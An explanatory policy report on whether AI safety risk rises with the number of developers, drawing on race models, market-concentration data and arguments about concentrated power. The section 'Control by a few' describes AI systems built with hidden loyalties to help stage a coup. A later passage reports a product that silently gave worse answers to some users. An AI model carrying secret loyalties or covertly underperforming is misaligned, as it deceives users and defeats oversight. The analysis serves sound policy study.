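# Are many small AI developers riskier than a few large ones?

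## What the question asks and how risk adds up across developers

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers are organisations that train AI models, not firms that only build products on someone else's model. They range from companies that spend billions of dollars a quarter to start-ups with a few hundred staff. People who work on AI policy disagree about how this mix affects safety. Some think a few large developers are safer, because a government can watch a few firms closely and because large firms have more money for precautions. Others think having only a few large developers gives too few people too much power and exposes too many people to the same mistake.

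The question matters to lawmakers, who have to decide whether AI rules should exempt small developers, and to competition authorities, who have to decide how hard to push for new entrants. The economists Korinek and Vipra (2024) recount in *Concentrating Intelligence* that the American, British and EU competition authorities issued a joint statement in July 2024 raising concerns about concentrated control of the inputs to AI. They add that attempts to make the market more competitive may conflict with efforts to make AI safe. For instance, letting anyone download a model helps competition but may be unacceptable if the model is dangerous enough.

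### How risk adds up

Total risk depends on how many developers are able to cause a given harm, how likely each one is to cause it, how bad a single failure would be, and whether failures tend to come together. Write N for the number of developers and p for the chance that any one of them causes the harm in a year. If they fail independently of each other, the chance that all of them get through the year is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, and the chance of at least one failure is

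1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose three developers each have a 1% chance of a failure. The chance of no failure is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97%, which leaves about a 3% chance of at least one. With thirty developers at 1% each, that chance rises to about 26%, which is the simple argument against having many developers. But if each of the thirty has a tenth of the risk, or 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure is again about 3%.

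The number of developers therefore matters only if the risk from each one does not shrink in proportion to its activity, and whether it does depends on the harm. If thirty chatbot developers divide the users that three would otherwise share, each has a tenth as many users and, if equally careful, roughly a tenth of the risk of giving someone dangerous medical advice. The risk of theft does not shrink this way, because a spy who wants a copy of a powerful model needs only one badly guarded firm, and a firm with a tenth of the customers is not ten times harder to break into.

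Most real risks probably combine a fixed risk per developer with a risk that depends on the amount of activity. Suppose every developer carries a fixed risk of 0.1%, and the industry's activity carries another 3%, divided equally among developers. The total risk is then about 3.3% with three developers and about 5.8% with thirty. This increase is much smaller than the rise from 3% to 26% when all the risk is fixed per developer. Most of the evidence on firm size from other industries bears on how large the fixed part is and whether small firms take less care per unit of activity.

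Risk also accumulates over time when there are only a few developers. Three developers, each with a 1% risk per year, reach the same 26% cumulative risk after ten years as thirty developers do after one, because both add up to thirty developer-years.

The harm from a failure can also depend on the developer's size. Suppose a failure at one of three large developers does 100 units of harm, and a failure at one of thirty small developers does 10 because it reaches a tenth as many people. If each developer has a 1% chance of failing each year, the average harm is 3 units a year in both cases. The thirty would have smaller, more frequent failures, so anyone who doubts that society would recover from a large failure has a reason to prefer them. But if a model helps someone start a pandemic, the damage doesn't depend on how many customers its developer had, so for harms like this, thirty developers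 at 1% each are about ten times as bad as three.

All of this assumes that developers fail independently. Developers who build on the same base model might instead share a flaw, so that either all of them fail or none does. With thirty such developers, the chance of at least one failure in a year falls from 26% to 1%, but any failure would involve all thirty at once. The average number of failures a year is 0.3 in either case.

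### What "small" means

A developer can be small in revenue, staff, assets or training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Some developers are small by one measure and large by another, and the clearest example is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. *An update on AI's most important number*, by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, puts every specialist developer except OpenAI and Anthropic below $1 billion a year in revenue in late 2025, including xAI before SpaceX acquired it. Yet Epoch AI also estimates, in figures published beside its capability scores, that xAI's Grok 4 used far more training compute than OpenAI's GPT-5. The capability score in the last column combines many separate tests.

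| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (operations) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

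Epoch AI labels the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but the differences are large enough to hold even if the figures are well off. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, used roughly an eightieth of Grok 4's compute and scored about the same half a year later. A rule with a threshold of 10^26 operations would cover Grok 4 but not GPT-5, which is one reason legal definitions of a large developer are contentious. The table also includes a small model from a large firm, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

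Headcount is a poor substitute for revenue as a measure of a developer's size. OpenAI and Anthropic earn a remarkable amount per employee, according to Epoch AI, so they would look smaller under a rule based on headcount than under one based on sales. Headcounts are also hard to compare because Epoch AI's *AI companies* database includes support staff in OpenAI's total but counts only the main AI division at a company like Google, where support staff may belong to other divisions.

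A firm's assets determine whether it could pay for harm it caused, and even well-known developers may have fewer assets than they appear to. Many rent their computing power from cloud companies, so a court could not seize those computers to pay a claim. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* compares accounts in which Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai each spent two to three times what they earned, with more than half of the spending going to compute. A developer with billions in revenue can still depend on its next round of investment to settle a large claim.

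### The market in late 2026

Concentration is the extent to which a few firms account for most of a market. Economists usually measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A market with one firm scores 10,000, and a market with ten equal firms scores 1,000. American competition agencies treat markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

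By that standard the market for AI models looks open, at least on the figures that Akimitsu (2026) compiled in *Artificial Intelligence*. Usage in July 2026 scored 1,149, about what nine equal firms would score, and the largest provider had 19%. A count of frontier models (the most capable of their time) by developer scored only about 490 for 2025.

Both numbers probably make the market look more open than it is. The usage data come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that most people who use Anthropic's Claude probably do not use it through OpenRouter. The count by developer includes 164 models for one year, which is a broad definition of the frontier, and it gives each model the same weight however many people use it.

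Measuring concentration by spending gives a different result. *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*, from the technology site The Decoder, reports a survey of 100 executives at large companies by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The executives expected OpenAI to take 53% of their spending on models in 2026, with 18% each for Anthropic and Google. Those three shares alone give an index of about 3,460, nearly double the American line. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI, and the survey leaves out small firms and consumers. heise online's *Changing of the guard* describes a mid-2025 report by another investor, Menlo Ventures, which also counted start-ups and put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, 32% to 25%. The level of concentration therefore depends heavily on whose spending a survey counts.

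A handful of firms develop the most capable models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* tracks five top developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to take most of the revenue, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about 10% of those two companies' combined total. A somewhat larger group of companies consider themselves close enough to the frontier to need a plan for severe risks. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated such a plan in 2025.

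Some months behind come the developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Many of these developers are Chinese. Estimates of the delay vary with the test:

- On general capability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of four months since January 2026.
- On hacking skills, the same group found six to seven months in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute had found four to seven, as Semafor reported in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).
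- An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, found four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests whose questions are private.

The last comparison suggests that some open-weight models do better on familiar tests than they would on new work. Four months is therefore probably a low estimate of the delay, though nobody puts it at several years.

Far more firms build on other people's models than develop their own. Korinek and Vipra noted in 2024 that OpenAI's customers had already made more than 100,000 customised versions of ChatGPT.

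### Developing, supplying and using

Two people can disagree about whether AI is concentrated because one is thinking of who develops the models and the other of who runs or uses them. A single developer can publish a model that hundreds of companies offer to customers, and dozens of developers can depend on the same few data centres.

Supply is more concentrated than development in some respects. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. The developers use a smaller share. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the combined share used by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at 20% to 30% at the end of 2025, with roughly another 15% used by the AI laboratories of Google and Meta. Further back in the supply chain, there is almost no competition.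 Akimitsu gives the advanced packaging of AI chips a concentration score of 8,100, and one company makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips.

Use is the least concentrated. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, and each decides what to ask for.

The right N in the formula depends on which of these a harm comes from. For an accident while training a model more capable than any before it, N is perhaps five. For deliberate misuse, N is closer to the number of people who can get a capable model without working safeguards, which grows quickly once a comparable open-weight model appears. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card match the frontier within about a year. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3,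 an open-weight model from Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack. Limiting the number of frontier developers would do little to prevent such misuse unless the limit also covered developers a few months behind.

### Why the frontier has so few firms

The main reason is cost. Korinek and Vipra divide a developer's costs into a large fixed cost for training the basic model, a smaller fixed one for adapting it to each kind of work, and a low cost for answering each request. If training costs F, each request costs c and the developer answers q requests, the average cost of a request is F/q + c, which falls as q rises. The computing power to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost an estimated $130 million. Spread over a million users, that is $130 each; over a hundred million, it is $1.30. The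 same model can write code and plan holidays, so a developer can spread the training cost over many products as well as many customers.

Spending on compute for frontier models had been growing about threefold a year, and Korinek and Vipra argued that this growth reduces the number of developers a market of a given size can support. They noted that the market was also growing, and did not claim to know which effect would be larger. Their description of the market changed quickly between drafts. In September 2023 they described a market with one clear leader, OpenAI, and by November 2024 they counted 16 developers with models better than the original GPT-4.

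Two years later, both forces look stronger. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so a newcomer at the frontier needs far more money than one did in 2024. Revenue has also grown enormously, but most of it has gone to the leaders. Matching last year's models has become much cheaper, so open-weight developers can stay within months of the frontier on a fraction of the leaders' budgets.

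It is uncertain how long poorer developers can keep up with richer ones. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI considers whether poorer developers can make up such a gap in spending by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on answers from the leaders' models. Richer developers can also invent and copy, so only the third route clearly favours poorer ones. Epoch AI guesses, from evidence it admits is patchy, that training on rivals' answers shrinks the gap several-fold but does not close it.

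The number of frontier developers could shrink further through a feedback loop described by Korinek and Vipra, in which the developer with the best model uses it to build the next one faster and so pulls ahead of the rest. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive. By October the value of the coding agents used by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month, according to Epoch AI. This figure measures how much the researchers use the tools and is weak evidence of how much faster they work, but a developer with less compute would struggle to match that use.

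## The case that fewer developers are safer

If the frontier shrinks to two or three firms, some researchers will see that as good for safety. "The more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes," Wioletta Dziuda of the University of Chicago said in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. She thinks developers who compete to be first spend less on safety than they would if they could rely on each other to go slowly. Two other arguments are that having more developers makes it more likely that one will badly misjudge a danger, and that a handful of firms may be able to agree to slow down where thirty could not.

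*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI. Competition between developers or states tied for the most severe. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. The question did not address how many firms take part, though. The experts also thought practical precautions could bring the risk from competition below 10%, but they did not think the same of the risk from centralised power.

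### The original race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that much of the later work on AI races refers back to. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

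In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is called "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ sets how much skill matters compared with skimping on safety. When µ is large, teams differ widely in capability, so skimping on safety seldom changes who wins.

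Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the position of AI researchers at the time, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε faces a gain and a loss:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/µ.
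- If it was going to win anyway, which has probability 1/n, its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. The loss is ε/n.

Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the loss, which happens at

s = µ/(en)

The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety and there is no risk.

The number of teams matters because a team in a crowded race will probably lose, so its own corner-cutting will probably never cause a disaster. As more teams join, each can expect less harm from its own corner-cutting but the same benefit.

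The table gives the chance of disaster under the model's formulas when µ = 2 and e = 1.

| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

Competition is more dangerous when developers know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut back on safety to stay ahead.

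Extra teams do not always add risk. Armstrong and colleagues write that they do when nobody knows any team's capability, but the formula gives zero risk as long as µ is at least en, which covers up to eight teams when µ = 4 and e = 0.5. If each team knows its own capability, adding a third team at those values lowers the risk from 4.7% to 3.1%, because only weak teams gamble and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak. The risk then rises to 4.0% with five teams and 34% with ten.

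The model is better evidence about the effect of adding a fourth or fifth frontier developer than about the effect of adding dozens of small ones. It draws every team's capability from the same range, so every team has a fair chance of finishing first. A start-up with a hundredth of the leaders' computing power probably has no such chance, and it gives the leaders little reason to hurry. The model also leaves out any harm from teams that finish second or later.

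### What later models change

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result with a different model. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people across a wide range of mental work. The industry has a fixed pool of resources, and each firm divides its share between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, more of the pool goes to speed. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, and taking part gives them a chance of winning.

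The same model gives a reason to prefer a few well-funded developers to a few poorly funded ones. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the chance of disaster reverses at the critical number of firms. With few firms, extra money can make the race safer because the firms spend some of it on safety. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

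Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to put numbers on the effect. The model covers a period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research but risks losing the market to a rival. A developer accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the industry's total hazard by at least

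N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of developers, and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much they prefer earlier profits. The formula multiplies r by N because each developer counts only its own share of the danger. The other term measures the incentive to win the prize, where κ is how much finishing early improves the odds of winning and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's values, the required reduction is 5.0% a month for two developers, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four.

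In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Gan assumed the 75%, taking it from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the levels mean little by themselves. The increase is more informative because it comes entirely from stronger incentives to race, as Gan gives each developer a smaller share of the hazard when more join. When Gan instead gives every developer a fixed hazard, total risk still rises with the number of developers in the cases tested, although each developer may race less hard.

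Gan's results also show that the number of developers matters much less than the rules they work under. If one rule sets the pace for all three developers, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%, whereas removing one developer lowers it only to 53%. Complete openness would slow developers as much as the common rule does, because nobody can get ahead when everyone publishes every finding immediately. Gan treats complete openness as an ideal case because real developers publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

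In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh question whether racing is inevitable. In their model, two firms can each speed up or pause at any time and can see what the other is doing. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and once the leading firm gets ahead of that research, a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible. The firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high, the leader has too much to lose and pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At levels of danger in between, either outcome can sustain itself. Self-interest can therefore produce restraint without government intervention, provided the firms believe the danger is serious.

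Fudenberg and Koh also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about whether developers' knowledge of each other's capabilities makes a race safer. They find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build up a lead before the other notices. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, each team chooses once and cannot respond to what the others do, so it can use what it knows only to decide when to gamble. AI developers release models every few months and watch each other closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that firms can respond to each other is more realistic. If it is right, having few developers helps most when they can also see each other's unreleased work.

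A two-firm model cannot show what a third or tenth firm would do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has the same limitation and acknowledges that the real race may have many players.

### How people behave in a race

Experiments support one part of the theory, that people take more risks when a rival does. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up participants to play AI companies. In each round a player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices raised the chance of a setback if the player won, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

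Neither raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% nor people's general attitude to risk made a significant difference to how often they chose the unsafe option, contrary to the two hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. A player's odds of making an unsafe choice rose by more than 80% if their rival had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, although this result was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis.

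The finding about rivals is fairly convincing, but it came from an exploratory search and needs to be replicated. Every race had two players, so the experiment could not test whether more competitors make people less careful. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies, but AI models play the companies. The models followed more extreme strategies than people do, so they are a poor guide to how managers would react to extra rivals.

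### The most optimistic developer decides

Having more developers can be dangerous even if none of them is racing. Suppose several developers could each publish a powerful model's parameters, and all of them want only what is best for the world. Each separately estimates whether publishing would do more good than harm. If it would do more harm, most will probably see that, but the parameters will be published if even one doesn't. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. The developer with the most favourable estimate determines the outcome, and the more developers there are, the further that estimate is likely to be above the truth.

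In their model each actor's estimate is the true value plus a random error, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Say the true value of publishing is −1. An actor publishes by mistake if its error is greater than +1, which has a probability of about 16%. The chance that at least one of N actors does so is

1 − 0.84^N

The chance that someone publishes is about 40% with three developers, 58% with five and 99% with thirty. The curse is weaker when the harm is more obvious. If the true value is −2, each developer has only a 2.3% chance of getting it wrong, so that chance falls to about 7% with three developers and 50% with thirty. The argument therefore applies best where well-meaning experts disagree, as they do about many open-weight releases.

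Having fewer decision-makers also makes it more likely that nobody publishes when publishing would be good. If publishing has a value of +1, a single developer would wrongly hold back 16% of the time, while the chance that three developers all hold back is only 0.4%.

The curse could be weaker in practice. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but AI developers read the same research and often run the same tests, so extra developers probably add less risk than it implies. Developers can also allow for the curse by asking what they should believe if everyone else has decided against publishing. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, under certain assumptions, four actors should each wait until their estimate is above 1 rather than 0. In the example with a true value of −1, that cuts the chance of a mistaken release from about 50% to 9%. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*,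 a post on the forum LessWrong, also makes this point and argues that people wrongly assume the curse affects every group of actors. But the correction requires developers to know roughly how many others could publish, and to care more about the common good than about market share.

History also provides evidence against the argument. Bostrom and colleagues admit that much progress came from people who ignored the majority, and that following the majority might have kept Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, the secret American study of the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this its main objection. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. A published AI model is also harder to take back than most bold ideas, because nobody can recall the copies.

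One of their examples shows how hard it is to keep the number of decision-makers small. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept it secret. Then the staff of an American magazine, *The Progressive*, worked out the mechanism and published it. A limit on frontier developers would likewise last only until open-weight developers caught up.

### Safety work as a fixed cost

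Much of the work of making a model safe, such as developing tests for dangerous skills, costs about the same whether the model has a million users or a hundred million. Large developers can spread this cost over more customers, as they do with the cost of training. If an industry can afford $3 billion a year for such work, three developers could spend $1 billion each, while thirty could spend only $100 million each and would repeat much of each other's work.

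Sharing safety methods weakens this argument, because once one developer publishes a method, the others can adopt it at little cost. The cost of some safety work, such as monitoring conversations for attempts to build weapons, also grows with use.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines who pays for safety work that benefits many firms at once. In its model, one developer supplies an AI model to several firms that build competing products on it, such as customer-service chatbots for travel agencies. The developer can pay for safety training that helps all the firms, and each firm can pay for extra training that helps only its own product. Accidents such as bad legal advice cost the firms money.

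Competition leads these firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. The developer may spend too little, because it negotiates a fee with each firm and receives only part of what its safety work is worth to them.

The main version of this model has only one developer, and all the competition is among its customers, so it is not a direct reply to the race models. Also, although the firms spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit, safety does not necessarily improve as more firms enter. Suppose the products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and that doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents. With ten firms, each has twice the safety data that would maximise joint profit, compared with 15% more when there are two. But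 each of the ten firms also earns less, and has about a third less safety data than each firm would if there were only two. Once there are enough firms, the developer finds it worthwhile to do most of the safety work itself, and safety rises again.

Tsoy's model supports a market with few developers and many firms building on their systems about as well as it supports competition. It also leaves out catastrophic risks, so it applies to everyday errors and has little bearing on the disasters in the race models.

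### Agreeing to slow down

A few developers may be able to agree to stop racing. If a pact needs every developer to join and each has an independent 90% chance of joining, it succeeds 73% of the time with three developers and 4% of the time with thirty. Bostrom and colleagues treat cases like this, where any one actor can spoil a plan that needs everyone, as the reverse form of the unilateralist's curse.

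In Gan's model of three developers, one developer slowing down alone reduces the chance of catastrophe about a quarter as much as a rule that binds all three. If one nearly stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. A voluntary pact would not last in this model, because each developer would gain by speeding up again. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, and expect rivals to slow down if a firm can convincingly commit itself to caution.

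In 2026 the leading developers began to discuss this openly. In an open letter in July, computer scientists (more than 1,300, according to Fudenberg and Koh) asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing frontier AI. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down together so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

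Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies. The Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes their argument that the public exchange amounted to an agreement between competitors, and that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Amodei had foreseen the problem and wrote that it would help if the government would mediate talks between developers "or at least enable" them.

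The suit exposes a weakness in the case for having few developers. A small group of dominant firms can most easily agree to slow down, but antitrust law exists largely to stop such groups from agreeing to compete less. Gan thinks the law could distinguish an agreement on the speed of research from one on prices, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. A law that set the pace for everyone would avoid the problem and make the number of developers matter less, because they would no longer need to agree among themselves.

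So far the government has not set a pace. On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and outside audits. Gan points out that the accord does not limit speed, so each developer gains as much from racing as before. The audits might lead developers to do more safety work, but in the model developers respond to safer conditions by going faster. Even if all three developers in the model devote five times as much of their computing power to safety, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%.

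Critics of pacing say government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms. A pact between the leading developers also leaves out those just behind them. If open-weight models are about four months behind, a pause longer than that would let some of them catch up. Their developers might also slow down, to the extent that they depend on copying the leaders, but nobody knows by how much.

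### A single project

Taken to its conclusion, the argument favours a single developer. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and mention joint projects as a way to reduce enmity between nations and groups. A project with no rival has no reason to cut corners for speed. If N is 1 in Gan's formula, the prize term disappears and only the discount rate remains, as also happens under a common rule.

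Merging developers into one project has an advantage over binding them to a common rule, because it leaves no competing firms to watch. Separate developers can still gain by secretly breaking the rule, so someone has to monitor them all. Someone would still have to check the merged project itself.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see merit in a public project that puts safety ahead of speed. This proposal differs because it adds a developer to the market without closing any. In their model, a cautious public entrant can encourage private firms to be more careful. UChicago News reports that Switzerland is working on a similar project.

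None of these models includes the danger of giving one organisation so much power, or the chance that a single project makes a mistake that nobody else is in a position to notice. They also mostly leave out the developers who would remain outside the project. An American project that absorbed every American developer would still face Chinese ones, and officials might accept more danger to stay ahead of a foreign power than a company would to win customers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls such a contest "global Russian roulette" and warns that governments could come to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind.

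## The case that many developers are safer

People who prefer many developers worry about who would control AI as well as about accidents. If one company alone had the most powerful models, it could do great harm with them even if they worked as intended. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) warned that the dominant vision of AI tended to concentrate power and decisions in "an engineering elite". Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons. He still thinks it is a mistake to let a handful of private companies decide who may work at the frontier.

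People who think many developers are safer argue that a regulator with only a few firms to watch comes to depend on them, that outsiders catch mistakes insiders miss, and that independent developers are unlikely to all make the same mistake.

### Control by a few

The danger is easiest to see with a single developer. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson considered that case in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies how societies might handle advanced AI.

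They argue that if the West merged its AGI projects, the combined project would have more resources than any of the separate ones, and no Western rival would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose its misconduct. It would not have to sell its best systems to keep up with competitors, so everyone else might have only weaker ones. It would probably also work more closely with the American government, since a single project would get more of the president's attention than each of several would.

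At worst, a small group could seize power permanently. An ordinary coup needs the help of soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could replace these people. A head of state could staff the army with AI systems loyal to one person, or a developer could hide such a loyalty in systems it sells to the army. Forethought points out that a single project could hide a loyalty more easily, because fewer independent experts would be able to find it.

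Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that a single project is "probably net bad", though they are very unsure. They think regulation could control much of the racing between Western companies, and they expect a merged project to make China speed up and try harder to steal the technology. The project's designers could add safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. But a project with enormous power might ignore these safeguards, whereas a company with competitors has to sell good products to survive.

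This is a much better argument for having three developers than for having thirty. Three rivals can already expose each other's misconduct, and each has a reason to sell its best systems. A thirtieth developer checks the leaders only if its models are good enough to replace theirs or to help people defend themselves. Open-weight developers a few months behind the frontier probably meet that standard now, but they would stop meeting it if one company used its own AI to pull far ahead. More developers also means more executives who could try to seize power, so the argument depends on the other developers being strong enough to stop them.

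### Regulators that depend on the industry

Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee, does not require bribery. The computer scientists Parth Asawa and Joseph Gonzalez observe in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (2026) that most people who know frontier models well work for the companies that make them. A government that wants advice therefore has to ask the firms it is regulating. Those firms may sincerely believe their arguments about safety and still end up with rules that keep competitors out. Frazier (2026) warns in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that the companies are also drawing professors and students away from universities, which leaves society with fewer independent experts.

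Each firm also has more to gain from lobbying when there are few firms. Suppose a favourable rule is worth $300 million to the industry and costs $20 million to lobby for. One of three equal firms would gain $100 million, so it would be willing to pay the whole cost itself. One of thirty would gain only $10 million, so it would leave the lobbying to others unless the firms shared the cost through a trade association.

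Asawa and Gonzalez do not measure how far regulatory capture has gone, and one of their examples fits the theory poorly. In June 2026 the American government directed Anthropic to suspend access to two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Asawa and Gonzalez call the effect on safety debatable and cite the episode as a reason to have more neutral experts. They may be right, but a captured regulator would be unlikely to start by suspending a leading company's products.

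Their remedy is to create public-interest institutions with the money and computing power to do frontier research, so that governments can get advice from people who do not work for the developers. Such institutions could help regardless of how many developers there are.

### More people looking for mistakes

Konwinski describes safety as "error correction" and says medicine and aviation improved because people could openly challenge assumptions. Having many people check developers' models makes finding a flaw more likely, by the same arithmetic that counts against having many developers. If each outside team independently has a 10% chance of finding a dangerous flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 65% with ten teams and 96% with thirty.

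Few outsiders can currently study frontier models closely. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then at Princeton, argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that if only a few companies can build these models, only their researchers have the deep access that safety research needs. Outside testers examine frontier models, but according to Asawa and Gonzalez, the companies decide who gets access, what the testers may study and how much they may publish.

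Konwinski cites a policy Anthropic introduced in 2026 as an example of what can go wrong. It let the company's product silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing AI. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected that users would not know. The critics did not need to be developers to get the policy reversed.

Outsiders can check models even if the number of developers stays the same. A law could require the largest companies to let independent researchers examine their models. Publishing a model's parameters gives outsiders far more access, but Asawa and Gonzalez concede that nobody has found a way to enforce safeguards on a model after its release. Konwinski himself proposes a "research commons", an organisation that would give researchers from many institutions the computing power to work at the frontier. He admits that even a well-funded commons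 could not match the budgets of the largest companies. It would add one serious developer, a much smaller change than replacing a few large companies with many small ones.

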